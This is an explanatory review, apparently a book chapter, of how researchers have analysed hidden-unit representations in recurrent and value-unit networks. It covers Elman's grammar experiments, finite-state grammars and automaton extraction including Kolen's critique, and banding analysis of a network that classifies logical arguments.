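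Elman also tested the trained network on 10,000 new sentences in which a new word, "zog", appeared wherever "man" could have. Without further training, "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. Elman compared this to how people guess the meaning of an unfamiliar word. The result also supports Plate's point. The network had learned nothing about "zog" itself, so the word's position in the tree must have depended mostly on the preceding words.

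### One word, many vectors

The most important finding for the question of symbols came from the unaveraged hidden-layer vectors, which were never exactly the same for two occurrences of a word. All the vectors for "boy" lay close together, but within that group, with some exceptions, those for "boy" at the start of a sentence clustered together, as did those for "boy" at the end. Vectors at the end were further grouped by the words before them. The vectors for "girl" were arranged in the same way.

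Philosophers call the word "boy" a type and each occurrence of it a token. A symbolic program usually stores one symbol for the type and distinguishes its tokens by attaching an index or by binding the symbol to something else, such as a slot for the subject of the sentence. In Elman's network, the region of the hidden space identifies the type and the exact position within that region identifies the token, so no index is necessary. Elman expressed the parallel between "boy" and "girl" as an analogy, in which two occurrences of "John" have the same spatial relation to each other as the corresponding occurrences of "Mary".

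If the shift in position is the same for every noun, it adds only one direction to the space, however many nouns there are. That would answer part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection that a scheme of features would need nearly as many features as there are sentences. Elman's 1990 sentences were too simple to test this seriously, since the longest had three words and none contained another sentence.

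### Sentences inside sentences

Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, used a grammar that allows relative clauses, which are clauses that describe a noun, as in "boys who Mary chases". The vocabulary was eight nouns (four singular and their plurals), the names John and Mary, twelve verb forms, "who" and a full stop. The rules were:

- A sentence is a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop.
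- A noun phrase is a name, a noun, or a noun with a relative clause.
- A verb phrase is a verb, with or without a noun phrase as its object.
- A relative clause is "who" followed either by a noun phrase and a verb phrase, or by a verb phrase alone.

A noun phrase can contain a relative clause, and a relative clause can contain a noun phrase, so the rules can apply to their own output without limit. Linguists call this recursion. Verbs had to agree with their subjects in number. "Chase" and "feed" required an object, "see" and "hear" allowed one, and "walk" and "live" forbade one. In "dog who cat chases sees girl", the object of "chases" is "dog", which has already appeared, so no noun may follow "chases". The network had to learn to leave this gap using only correct sentences as examples.

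Elman gave the network layers of 26, 10, 70, 10 and 26 units, with 70 context units attached to the middle layer. The two layers of 10 compress the one-unit-per-word codes. Training failed when the network was given the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded in four stages, each with 10,000 sentences shown five times. The first stage had only simple sentences, and the share containing relative clauses rose to 25%, 50% and 75% in the later stages. In *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993), Elman used this result to argue that the limits of young minds may help children learn language.

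On new sentences from the same grammar, the error against the true probabilities was 0.177, compared with 12.45 before training and 1.92 for a network that activated all its outputs equally. The mean cosine was 0.852. The individual predictions are more informative:

| Words so far | Predicted next |
|---|---|
| boy | a singular verb or "who" |
| boys | a plural verb or "who" |
| boy lives | a full stop |
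| boy sees | a full stop or a noun |
| boy chases | a noun |
| boys who Mary | a verb that takes an object |
| boys who Mary chases | a main verb that agrees with "boys" |

In the last row, the two most recent words, "Mary chases", would call for a noun in a simple sentence. The network instead predicted a verb that agrees with "boys" rather than "Mary", so it must have retained information about "boys" through the later words, including a second subject.

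### Principal components and the path of a sentence

A cluster tree is a poor tool for finding that information because it shows which states are similar but not the order in which the network passes through them. Elman wanted to plot the network's states during a sentence as a path, but 70 dimensions can't be plotted directly, and there is no reason to expect the interesting differences to line up with single hidden units. He therefore used principal component analysis, which replaces the 70 units with 70 new axes, each a weighted combination of all the units, and orders the axes by how much the vectors vary along them.

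The analyst records the hidden vectors and computes their covariance matrix, a table of how much each unit varies and how strongly each pair of units varies together. The new axes are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. For example, in the four vectors from the NETtalk section, (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), the two units have averages of 0.5 and 0.475 and variances of 0.125 and 0.112. Their covariance is −0.1125, which is negative because one tends to be high when the other is low. The first eigenvector is about (0.73, −0.69), so moving along it raises the first unit and lowers the second.

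A vector's position on this axis is the sum of its entries after subtracting the averages and multiplying by the matching eigenvector entries. For the first vector, this is 0.73 × 0.4 + (−0.69) × (−0.375) = 0.55. The others are at 0.41, −0.45 and −0.51. This axis holds 98% of the variance, so one number per vector preserves the two groups in the cluster tree.

The second principal component of the 1991 network turned out to carry the number of the main subject. Elman plotted the positions on it, word by word, for two sentences that the network had never seen:

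| Step | First sentence | Second sentence | Positions on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | boy | boys | apart |
| 2 | who | who | apart |
| 3 | boys | boys | apart |
| 4 | chase | chase | apart |
| 5 | chases | chase | together |
| 6 | boy | boy | together |

The two sentences have the same words at steps 2 to 4, so any difference between the states at those steps must come from step 1 through the context units. The difference lasts until the main verb, the only place where the number of the first noun matters, and then disappears. In the simple sentences "boy hears boys" and "boys hear boys", where the verb comes right after the first noun, the paths separate at the first word and rejoin after the second.

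Depth of embedding appeared on principal components 1 and 11. The sentence "boy chases boy" traces a simple shape, with the subject at the lower left, the verb above it and further left, and the object near the upper middle. In "boy chases boy who chases boy", the relative clause traces roughly the same shape, moved to the left and slightly down. A second relative clause inside the first moves it further. The points for a relative clause lie closer to the noun it describes, whether that is the subject or the object. The displacement became less distinct after about three levels. Elman thought this did the most harm to sentences in which one clause interrupts another, because correct agreement there depends on tracking depth.

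Elman found component 11 by inspecting paths along different axes, and it accounts for less of the variance than the ten components before it. There is a fair chance of finding a pattern by chance when searching through 70 axes. In the finding's favour, the same pattern appeared in all the sentences of the same form, and the first and second components, which Elman also interpreted grammatically, are the two largest.

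### Role as position

Elman used three sentences to explain what he thought these plots showed: "The boy broke the window", "The rock broke the window" and "The window broke". "Boy", "rock" and "window" are always nouns, but "window" is a subject only in the last sentence. The three subjects also play different roles. The boy acts, the rock is the instrument, and the window is acted upon. Some connectionist models had dealt with this by giving each role its own unit and linking it to a unit for the word. The designer of such a network must decide in advance how many subjects a sentence may have, and a sentence with relative clauses may have several.

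In a plot of the 1991 network's hidden vectors on principal components 1 and 3, "boy" as a subject lay in the upper right and "boy" as an object lay below it. Another component separated nouns from verbs whatever their role. Verbs that require, allow or forbid an object also lay in different places. Elman concluded that a word's vector already carries its grammatical role, so the network has no separate symbol for "subject" to attach to it. He wrote, "There are no representations of words in isolation." Each move from one hidden state to the next does in a single step what a classical theorist would call retrieving a word and putting it in a slot.

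Elman compared the words of a sentence to the numbers of a combination lock. Each number moves the lock into a new state, and its effect depends on the numbers before it. The lock's final state depends on the whole sequence but doesn't contain the individual numbers. Elman called this kind of state functionally compositional, a term he took from the philosopher Tim van Gelder. Such a state has no classical constituents by Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition.

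### Were the classes already in the corpus?

The most serious objection to the 1990 tree is that one can get the same tree without a network. Chater and Conkey repeated Elman's experiment with 29 input units, 150 hidden units and the same kind of grammar. Their networks had a prediction error of about 0.2, compared with his 0.05. They suggested that this was because they used one input unit per word, but Elman's paper describes the same kind of code, so the difference remains unexplained.

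They then averaged the hidden states by the current word, as Elman had, and clustered the averages. The resulting tree separated nouns from verbs poorly and confused some of their subclasses. They reasoned that the current word may be the wrong thing to sort by, because a hidden state has to hold whatever helps to predict the next word. When they instead averaged the states that came just before each word, the nouns separated cleanly from the verbs and into their subclasses, though the verb subclasses were somewhat less distinct. Clustering the change that each word made to the hidden state worked about equally well.

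Chater and Conkey then clustered the 29 words without the network, using only the probabilities in the corpus of each possible next word. The resulting tree was very similar to the one they had obtained from the network by Elman's method, and had the same weaknesses. They reported similar matches between their other two measures and corresponding statistics of the corpus. They concluded that the hidden patterns reflect "quite directly the statistical structure of the sequences learnt".

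Steven Finch and Chater had already shown that the point holds beyond toy grammars. They took a large collection of messages from electronic discussion groups, counted which words appeared one or two places before and after each common word, and clustered the counts. The groups corresponded closely to known grammatical and semantic categories. In *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, Thornton (1994) concluded from this that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly describe a network's training text and reveal little about the network itself.

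This objection goes too far. A network trained on a corpus may not pick up a pattern in it, and the hidden-unit tree is evidence that this one did. Thornton accepted that the matching trees showed the networks to be sampling the relevant statistic. Elman would not have disputed the source of the classes, since he had written in 1990 that the network must learn them from co-occurrence. The objection does weaken a stronger reading, on which the network discovered abstract categories beyond what simple counting would give, because the tree would look the same either way.

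The 1991 results are harder to reduce to counts of neighbouring words. After "boys who Mary chases", the correct next verb depends on the first word, and a table of which words follow "chases" does not contain that information. A table of longer sequences could, but most long sentences from a recursive grammar never occur in the training set, and the network did well on new ones. The remaining objection is only that the network learned from the statistics of its input in some form, which is true of anything that learns from text.

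A word combination missing from the corpus provides a cleaner test, because its raw count is zero. Elman's 1998 paper *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* reported such a test, in reply to critics who held that these networks cannot use a word in a grammatical position where it never appeared in training. Elman trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object, and looked at its predictions after "the girl talks to". After 1,000 and 5,000 training trials, the predictions followed the raw statistics, and "boy" got much less activation than other human nouns. After 10,000 trials, the network predicted "boy" as well. The word had shared enough other contexts with "girl", "Sue" and "Bob" for its hidden representation to become similar to theirs, so the network treated it the same way in the new position.

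This shows that the network does more than reproduce counts. But a statistical method would also predict "boy" if it first grouped words by their neighbours, as Finch and Chater did, and then pooled the counts of each group. Elman added that the network is less likely to predict "boy" in the missing context when the word is frequent everywhere else, as if its absence were then informative. A good statistical learner would do the same. On the evidence of these experiments, "abstract category" and "pooled statistics" may describe the same thing at two levels, and it is not obvious that there is anything further to settle between them.

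The 1991 paper contains a reason for caution about assuming that the network uses the structure Elman found. In "boy chases boy who chases boy who chases boy", nothing later in the sentence depends on how deep the current clause is, so the network could have treated the second relative clause like the first. Yet the two clauses occupied different positions in the space of hidden-unit activations. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained networks of the same kind on sequences from finite-state grammars. Elman noted that those networks also kept distinctions that made no difference to the task.

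The case is better for grammatical number, since the network could not have predicted the right main verb without keeping the subject's number somewhere in its hidden state. The claim that it kept the number on component 2 is an inference from plots. One could test this by taking the hidden state after "boy who boys chase", changing its value on component 2 to the value it has after "boys who boys chase", leaving the other 69 components alone, and checking whether the predicted verb changes from singular to plural.

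## Networks trained on finite-state grammars

A finite-state grammar is a diagram of nodes connected by arrows, with a letter on each arrow. To produce a legal string, one follows arrows from the first node to the last and writes down the letters along the way. The nodes give the researcher a complete list of correct states before training starts, which can then be compared with the network's hidden vectors. Elman's 1991 grammar had no such list because it allowed clauses inside clauses without limit.

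The psychologist Arthur Reber used a small grammar of this kind to study how people learn artificial languages. It has six nodes, and every node except the last has two arrows leading out of it:

| Node | One arrow | Other arrow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T, to node 1 | P, to node 2 |
| 1 | S, back to node 1 | X, to node 3 |
| 2 | T, back to node 2 | V, to node 4 |
| 3 | X, to node 2 | S, to node 5 |
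| 4 | P, to node 3 | V, to node 5 |
| 5 (end) | | |

The string TXXVPS starts at node 0. T leads to node 1, X to node 3, the second X to node 2, V to node 4, P back to node 3 and S to node 5, where the string ends. Each letter labels two arrows that lead to different nodes, so the latest letter alone does not determine what can come next. After the first X the next letter must be X or S, and after the second it must be T or V. A machine that reads strings by moving through such a diagram is a finite-state automaton, and its only memory is the current node.

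### Six nodes in three hidden units

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a simple recurrent network with three hidden units to predict the next letter of strings from Reber's grammar. They generated 60,000 strings of 3 to 30 letters, choosing at random between the two arrows leaving each state of the grammar. Each of the two legal next letters therefore appeared about half the time, so the best possible prediction set both of their output units to 0.5. They counted a letter as predicted if its unit was above 0.3.

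By this standard the network predicted every letter of 20,000 legal strings. It was also tested on 130,000 strings of random letters, 260 of which happened to be legal. It accepted those 260 and rejected all the others.

With only three hidden units, it is possible to look at the activation vectors directly. These are the network's states on a string that begins TXX:

| Letter just read | Node reached | Hidden vector | Main predictions |
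|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | (0.84, 0.00, 0.28) | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| X | 3 | (0.74, 0.00, 0.93) | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| X | 2 | (0.06, 0.09, 0.99) | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

The input is the same in the last two rows, so the different predictions come from the context units.

A cluster analysis grouped the hidden vectors by node, regardless of the current letter. The network therefore worked much like the automaton, combining a code for the current node with the next letter to produce a code for the next node. With some starting weights, however, three-unit networks gave nodes 1 and 3 nearly the same vector and then could not tell the first X from the second. Both nodes allow the same next letters, S or X, but lead to different continuations.

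### States that keep the path

Within each cluster, the vectors formed smaller groups according to the letters that had led to the node. The strings T, TS and TSS all end at node 1, but each produced a slightly different vector, whereas an automaton would be in the same state after all three.

The division went further in a network with 15 hidden units. Only nodes 4 and 5 had a single cluster each, and the vectors for nodes 1, 2 and 3 were split according to the arrow that led to the node. (Node 4 has only one incoming arrow, so it could not have split this way.) The network was still a perfect recogniser, so correct behaviour does not require a close match between clusters and nodes. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues described the tidy three-unit result as the exception. They thought three units were too few to keep redundant information.

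The recurrent connections supply traces of the path even without training. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland clustered a network's hidden vectors before training it on a reduced version of the grammar with 12 strings, a control that Elman's word tree lacked. The untrained network's vectors already formed a cluster for each letter, subdivided by the preceding letters, though the distances between vectors were small. After 100 passes through the strings, training had grouped together letters with similar successors, and the path information had almost disappeared. By about 700 passes, the vectors for the two occurrences of a letter were clearly separate.

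Training can also teach a network to use these traces of earlier letters. The grammar allows 43 strings of three to eight letters, and Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a 15-unit network on 21 of them. TSSXXV and TSSSXXV both end at node 4, but the eight-letter limit allows P or V after the first and only a final V after the second. The network's outputs were 0.54 for P and 0.48 for V after the first, and 0.02 for P and 0.97 for V after the second. On the 22 strings it had not seen, it predicted a wrong letter in 10 of 165 cases and missed a legal one in another 10.

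Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland called a simple recurrent network trained on a finite-state grammar a graded state machine. The clearest example is a grammar in which the first letter, T or P, has to appear again at the end, with a simplified version of Reber's grammar in between. Because an automaton remembers only its current node, it needs two copies of the whole middle part, one for each first letter. A classical program would store the first letter, run the middle part as a subroutine and then retrieve the letter. The network instead had similar vectors for the same point in the middle part, shifted slightly according to the first letter. For example, the vector after TPVP was closer to the one after PPVP than to the one after TPV. Elman's vectors for "boy" shifted with context in a similar way.

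The shift is a fragile form of memory. After 900,000 training strings, the network clearly favoured the correct last letter in 75% of test strings and the wrong one in 6.3%, and had no clear preference in the rest. Back-propagation tends to make hidden vectors alike when they require the same output, so it reduces differences that are not yet useful. When Servan-Schreiber and colleagues made some letters in the middle of the string more likely after T and others more likely after P, the network got 100% right. The test strings did not contain this statistical difference, so the network could not have used it to predict their last letters. The researchers thought natural language was more like this second case.

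### Reading an automaton out of a network

If regions of hidden space act like the nodes of a grammar's state diagram, one can try to recover the diagram from the network. Extraction methods of the early 1990s divided the hidden space into regions, ran the network on many strings, and recorded which region each letter led to from each region. They then treated the regions as states and merged any two that accepted exactly the same continuations.

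Suppose that a network with two hidden units accepts strings containing an even number of 1s. It starts at (0.1, 0.2), a 1 takes it to (0.9, 0.3), and another 1 takes it to (0.2, 0.8). A third 1 takes it back near (0.9, 0.3), and a 0 never moves it far. Cutting each unit's range at 0.5 gives three occupied regions:

| Region (unit 1, unit 2) | After a 0 | After a 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low, low | high, low | yes |
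| high, low | high, low | low, high | no |
| low, high | low, high | high, low | yes |

The states "low, low" and "low, high" both accept. Each returns to itself on a 0 and goes to "high, low" on a 1. No string can distinguish them, so they merge, and the reduced machine has two states, even and odd. Merging them discards the same kind of redundant path information that the 15-unit network kept.

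In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues tried to extract a grammar they had not seen from trained networks. A computer program generated a random ten-state automaton, and they trained four networks to classify its strings of 0s and 1s as legal or illegal. Three of the networks learned the task. The researchers then divided each unit's range into q equal parts, which gives up to q^N regions for N units. The same ten-state machine appeared at q = 2 for one network and at q = 2, 3 and 4 for another. The other settings gave machines that all differed and usually had more than 100 states. Their rule was to choose the smallest machine that kept recurring, and that machine matched the hidden grammar exactly.

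The extracted machine also outperformed the networks, classifying all 65,535 strings of up to 15 digits correctly while the networks misclassified a small number, usually under 1%. This is useful for recovering the grammar, but it means the machine does not describe the network exactly. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, attributed such networks' errors on long strings to unstable hidden representations of the states. Das and Mozer treated the hidden vector as a discrete state blurred by noise, and added a clustering step to training to remove the noise.

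Extraction is harder when there is no known grammar to recover. In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues took 106 short sentences from a primary-school reader of about the 1950s and replaced each word with its category, such as noun or verb. A simple recurrent network with nine hidden units learned to predict the next category with 69% accuracy. They then grouped its hidden vectors with k-means, which chooses k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Where an input led from one cluster to several others, they kept only the most frequent transition.

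On the text used for training, the six-state machine predicted 43% of the categories, the eight-state machine 54% and the 18-state machine 60%. Larger machines did no better. A table that predicted each category from the two before it got 62%, with fewer rules than the 18-state machine. The eight-state machine was easier to read. Its three noun states, for instance, corresponded roughly to nouns early, late and very late in a sentence. These figures don't show that the network has eight states, or 18. The researchers had to choose the number of states as a compromise between accuracy and readability.

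### Kolen's objection

Kolen, in *Fool's Gold*, argued that extraction can produce an automaton from a network that does not work like one. He used the standard definition of a state, under which two conditions of a machine are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. A region of hidden space therefore counts as a state only if all its points are equivalent in this sense, and points that are close together may not be.

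One of his examples is a system with a single number x, which changes to 4x(1 − x) at each step. The output is A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above. Starting from 0.30, x takes the values 0.30, 0.84 and 0.54, so the outputs are A, B, B. Starting from 0.31, the values are 0.31, 0.86 and 0.49, so the outputs are A, B, A. A region that contains both starting points is therefore not a state. Narrower regions only postpone the problem, since the outputs from 0.300 and 0.301 still differ after eight steps. An analyst would see different outputs follow from what appeared to be the same state, and would find it very hard to tell a random machine with few states from a deterministic one with many.

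Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started it from a thousand points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step the network's states were on both sides of the output boundary, and by the fiftieth they had spread across its whole range of activity.

Kolen also argued that both the kind of machine found and its size depend on the observer. For example, an observer might check a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, writing "l" if it is on the left and "r" if it is on the right. Each turn gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. A set of wheels spinning at different speeds gives runs of every length. No finite automaton can produce exactly this set of strings, because it would have to count the r's without limit. The strings need a context-free grammar, the next more powerful type. If the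 observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels give strings that need a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still. Kolen concluded that the "researcher's bias" is what makes a continuous system equivalent to a finite automaton.

The wheel example is weaker than it looks, because each wheel gives at most three different strings with two regions, and only the whole collection of wheels shows unlimited counting. The argument from nearby points is stronger, but Kolen's three-unit network had no input and no task. The networks that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used tended to shrink small differences instead of magnifying them. With small random weights and the same letter repeated, a three-unit network settled into a fixed state after about three steps and a 15-unit network after about eight. Kolen's objection does seem right about Giles's settings,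 most of which gave machines with the wrong number of states. A test that the small machine passed and the others failed was available only because the grammar existed independently.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who only wants an automaton and throws the network away. It matters if the automaton is supposed to explain the network. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, pointed out that recurrent networks can learn languages that no finite automaton can process. A method that always returns a finite automaton would miss this.

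### Replies, and recent extraction methods

A recurrent network on a digital computer is, in one sense, always a finite automaton. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) notes that a network with D hidden units, each stored in k bits, is equivalent to an automaton with 2^(kD) states. Three 32-bit units give about 8 × 10^28 states, while Reber's grammar has six. The important question is whether a small automaton describes the network well.

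In one simple case, training itself produces the small automaton. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a network with 100 hidden units to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s, using all strings of up to ten digits. They gave every string its own state, rather than dividing the hidden space into regions, and merged two states only when the network assigned their strings the same activation vector. Any continuation must then affect both strings alike, so the merged states meet Kolen's definition.

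The extracted machine first grew into a tree with a branch for each training string. When the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they continued until the machine was finite. At that point the network also correctly classified much longer strings, up to the 10,000 digits that Van Rossem and Saxe tested. All 103,460 pairs that merged had the same future outputs. Van Rossem and Saxe explained the merging by gradient descent, which pulls nearby vectors together when they require the same outputs from then on. Vectors for short strings may stay apart, so some redundant states can remain.

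Another reply to Kolen is to infer the states from the network's answers instead of its hidden space. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown automaton through queries. The algorithm tests whether the network accepts particular strings and groups prefixes by which continuations the network accepts. In the even-or-odd task, "11" and the empty string belong to one state because they give the same answers whatever follows, while "1" belongs to another. Once the algorithm has a candidate machine, it looks for a string that the machine and the network classify differently and uses it to refine the machine. The states are defined by future behaviour, as Kolen required, and nobody has to choose a value of q.

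The choice of questions still matters. In *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) queried a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trained to recognise balanced brackets. An existing method, which assumes that the network rejects every unbalanced string and so never uses its answers on them, returned a correct two-state machine for balanced brackets. When da Silva and Yovine dropped this assumption, the machine grew to 53 states, because the transformer had accepted 9,535 of the 12,001 unbalanced strings that the algorithm tried. The algorithm did not draw those strings at random, so the proportion is not an error rate. Still, the two-state machine was badly wrong as a description of the network, although it matched the grammar.

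*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) states a similar limit on its own results. Its proofs of correctness apply to the automata extracted from the trained networks, and to the networks themselves only under additional conditions.

In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a process that moves at random among four hidden states and emits one of six symbols at each step. The study then grouped the hidden activations into four clusters with K-means to estimate how often the process moves from one state to another. When the symbols revealed the state clearly, the estimate had an error of 0.114, compared with 0.379 for shuffled labels, but an untrained transformer did almost as well, at 0.120. Training made a clear difference only when the symbols were moderately informative (an error of 0.221 with training and 0.271 without). When the symbols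 revealed little, the estimates were no better than chance.

The study also replaced an activation with one from another sequence, either from the same cluster or from a different one. If the network uses the states, a replacement from a different cluster should change its predictions more. It did so by a margin of 0.227 with clear symbols, 0.072 with moderately informative symbols, and 0.002 with the least informative ones.

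## The logic network and its bands

Unlike Elman's sentences and Reber's letter strings, many of Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples came from logic, such as the step from "P and Q" to "P". Such steps are hard to describe without mentioning symbols. A network that handles logical arguments is therefore a good place to look for symbols in hidden units, and finding them there would be awkward for connectionists.

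William Bechtel, a philosopher who taught logic, and Adele Abrahamsen built such a network to support the connectionist side. Their textbook *Connectionism and the Mind* (2002, first published in 1991) describes how students learned to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Some did not notice their mistakes even when the teacher went through the correct answer, and some changed right answers to wrong ones. Computer drills worked better. Many of the struggling students wrote out a template for each form of argument, compared each problem with the templates, and needed them less as they practised. This looked to Bechtel and Abrahamsen like learning to recognise patterns, and they suggested that people might handle written symbols in accordance with logic without manipulating any symbols internally.

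### The 576 arguments

Their problems came from twelve forms of argument, six valid and six invalid:

| Type | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p then q; p; so q | If p then q; q; so p |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q; so not p | If p then q; not p; so not q |
| Alternative syllogism | p or q; not p; so q | p or q; p; so not q |
| | p or q; not q; so p | p or q; q; so not p |
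| Disjunctive syllogism | Not both p and q; p; so not q | Not both p and q; not p; so q |
| | Not both p and q; q; so not p | Not both p and q; not q; so p |

Logic textbooks usually call the "or" arguments "disjunctive syllogism." Two different letters from A, B, C and D replace p and q, which gives 12 ordered pairs, and each letter may be negated or not, which gives 4 combinations for each pair. Each form therefore has 48 instances, and the twelve forms together have 576. Each of the three connectives, IF...THEN, OR and NOT BOTH, appears in 192 of them.

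Fourteen input units encode an argument. Each letter takes two units (A is 01, B is 10, C is 11 and D is 00), preceded by a unit that is on if the letter is negated. The connective also takes two units (IF...THEN is 11, OR is 01 and NOT BOTH is 10). The argument "If A, then not C; not C; therefore A" becomes 0 01 11 1 11 for the first premise, 1 11 for the second and 0 01 for the conclusion. Two of the three output units give the type of argument and the third gives its validity. The correct answer for this example is an invalid modus ponens.

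Bechtel and Abrahamsen used two hidden layers of ten sigmoid units each. They trained the network on a third of the arguments, and after 3,000 passes it got all 192 right. It then got 139 of another 192 right, where guessing would give 24. After further training on both sets, it got 161 of the last 192 right. Four of the 384 training arguments stayed wrong no matter how long training continued. On these, the network gave nearly the exact opposite of a target, and back-propagation hardly changes the weights in that case.

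This good performance does not show how the network solved the problems, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen did not analyse its hidden units. In *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*, Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues (1995) analysed the hidden units of their own network, trained on the same problems. Their network had the same 14 inputs and 3 outputs but only one hidden layer, with ten units, and it used a different kind of unit.

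### Value units

Michael Dawson and Don Schopflocher had introduced value units in 1992. A value unit adds up its weighted inputs like any other unit and then puts the sum through a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

activation = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

Here net is the sum of the weighted inputs and μ is the net input at which the unit responds most strongly. The activation is 1 when net equals μ, 0.46 when net is 0.5 above or below μ, and 0.04 when it is 1 above or below. A sigmoid unit, by contrast, stays on for every net input above a certain level.

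The bell curve makes some hard problems easy. The network in the first section needed two hidden units for "exclusive or", but a single value unit with two weights of 1 and a μ of 1 solves it with no hidden layer. When neither statement is true, the net input is 0 and the activation is 0.04. When one is true, the net input is 1 and the activation is 1. When both are true, the net input is 2 and the activation falls back to 0.04. This helps to explain why ten hidden units were enough for the logic problems. *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning* (Dawson and Medler, 1996) uses the same kind of network to identify edible mushrooms. Dawson and Medler also say that value units learn problems of this sort faster and generalise better.

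### The five steps

The main attraction of value units for Berkeley and his colleagues, though, was that their hidden units turned out to be easy to read. Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, sets out the method, which is now known as banding analysis, in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record the activity of each hidden unit for each pattern. Berkeley compares this to recording from single cells in a brain.
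3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Each pattern is one dot, and its horizontal position shows how active the unit was. Its vertical position is random and means nothing; it only keeps the dots from covering one another.
4. Mark the bands, which are groups of dots with clear gaps between them.
5. Find the definite features of the patterns in each band.

A unary definite feature is an input unit that has the same value in every pattern in the band, and a binary one is a pair of input units that are always equal, or always opposite, across the band. For example, if the letter in the second premise always matches the first letter of the first premise, the band has two pairs of equal inputs, because two units encode each letter. If exactly one of these two letters is negated in every pattern, their negation units form an opposite pair.

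This last step needs only simple statistics. Cengiz Gunay (2000) documented a program for this type of analysis that displays the average of each input over a chosen set of patterns and the correlation between every two inputs. An average of exactly 0 or 1 marks a unary feature, and a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 marks a binary one.

Very small bands can have definite features by accident. If the inputs were random bits, a given input would have the same value across three patterns one time in four, but across twelve patterns only about once in 2,000. Marking the bands takes the most judgment of any step, since somebody has to decide which gaps are wide enough. Berkeley calls it arguably the most crucial step.

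### A connective detector

Hidden unit 8 gave the cleanest result. (Berkeley and his colleagues numbered units from 0, so the inputs they call 3 and 4 are the two that encode the connective.) Its plot had three well-separated bands of equal size:

| Band | Patterns | Mean activity | Inputs 3 and 4 | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 0 1 | OR |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 1 1 | IF...THEN |
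| C | 192 | 0.82 | 1 0 | NOT BOTH |

Each band contains all the arguments with one connective and no others, so the unit's activity identifies the connective. Two weights are enough to produce a pattern like this. Suppose μ is 0, the weight from input 3 is 0.25, the weight from input 4 is −1.06, and all the other weights are close to zero. The net input is then −1.06 for OR, −0.81 for IF...THEN and 0.25 for NOT BOTH, and the activations are 0.03, 0.13 and 0.82. The actual weights may have been different, but these produce activations close to the published values.

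Berkeley points out in *Connectionism Reconsidered* that a network must take account of the connective to tell an invalid modus ponens from a valid disjunctive syllogism, so one can know before training that it will become sensitive to the connective. It was therefore predictable that the hidden layer would carry this information somewhere. More interestingly, a single unit carries the connective and nothing else.

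The label "connective detector" still describes the unit's activity more than its effect. Bands A and B are only 0.08 apart, and whether that difference matters depends on the unit's outgoing weights. The output units are also value units. If unit 8 connects to one of them through a weight of 5, the change from band A to band B shifts that output unit's net input by 0.4, which can lower its activity from 1 to 0.60. With a weight of 1, the same change can lower it only to 0.98, and the output unit would then in effect be receiving "NOT BOTH or something else". One could test whether the difference matters by holding unit 8 at 0.03 for the IF...THEN arguments and looking for new mistakes.

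According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, eight of the ten hidden units, including unit 8, were sensitive to the connective, and the bands of the other two had no interpretation.

### A unit that is harder to name

Most of the other units had no single job. Hidden unit 3 is Berkeley's example:

| Band | Patterns | Median activity | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | None |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | The connective is OR; the first letter of premise 1 is negated and is the same letter as the conclusion; the second letter of premise 1 is the letter in premise 2; premise 2 and the conclusion are not negated |
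| C | 86 | 0.99 | The first letter of premise 1 is the same letter as the conclusion; the second letter of premise 1 is the letter in premise 2 |

These counts add up to 554, so the table leaves 22 arguments unplaced. The unit is off for most arguments, and those arguments have nothing in common. Berkeley and his colleagues found similar bands near zero in several units and concluded that they hold whatever the unit's other bands do not respond to.

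Band B's long list of features describes only one kind of argument, the invalid "Not A or B; B; therefore A". Two of the twelve forms have the connective OR, a second premise about q and a conclusion about p: the valid "p or q; not q; so p" and the invalid "p or q; q; so not p". In Band B the first letter is negated and the conclusion isn't, so the conclusion must be "not p" and the argument is invalid. In that form premise 2 repeats q, and since premise 2 isn't negated, q isn't either. There are 12 ways of choosing the two letters, and the band has exactly 12 patterns, so it contains every argument of this kind.

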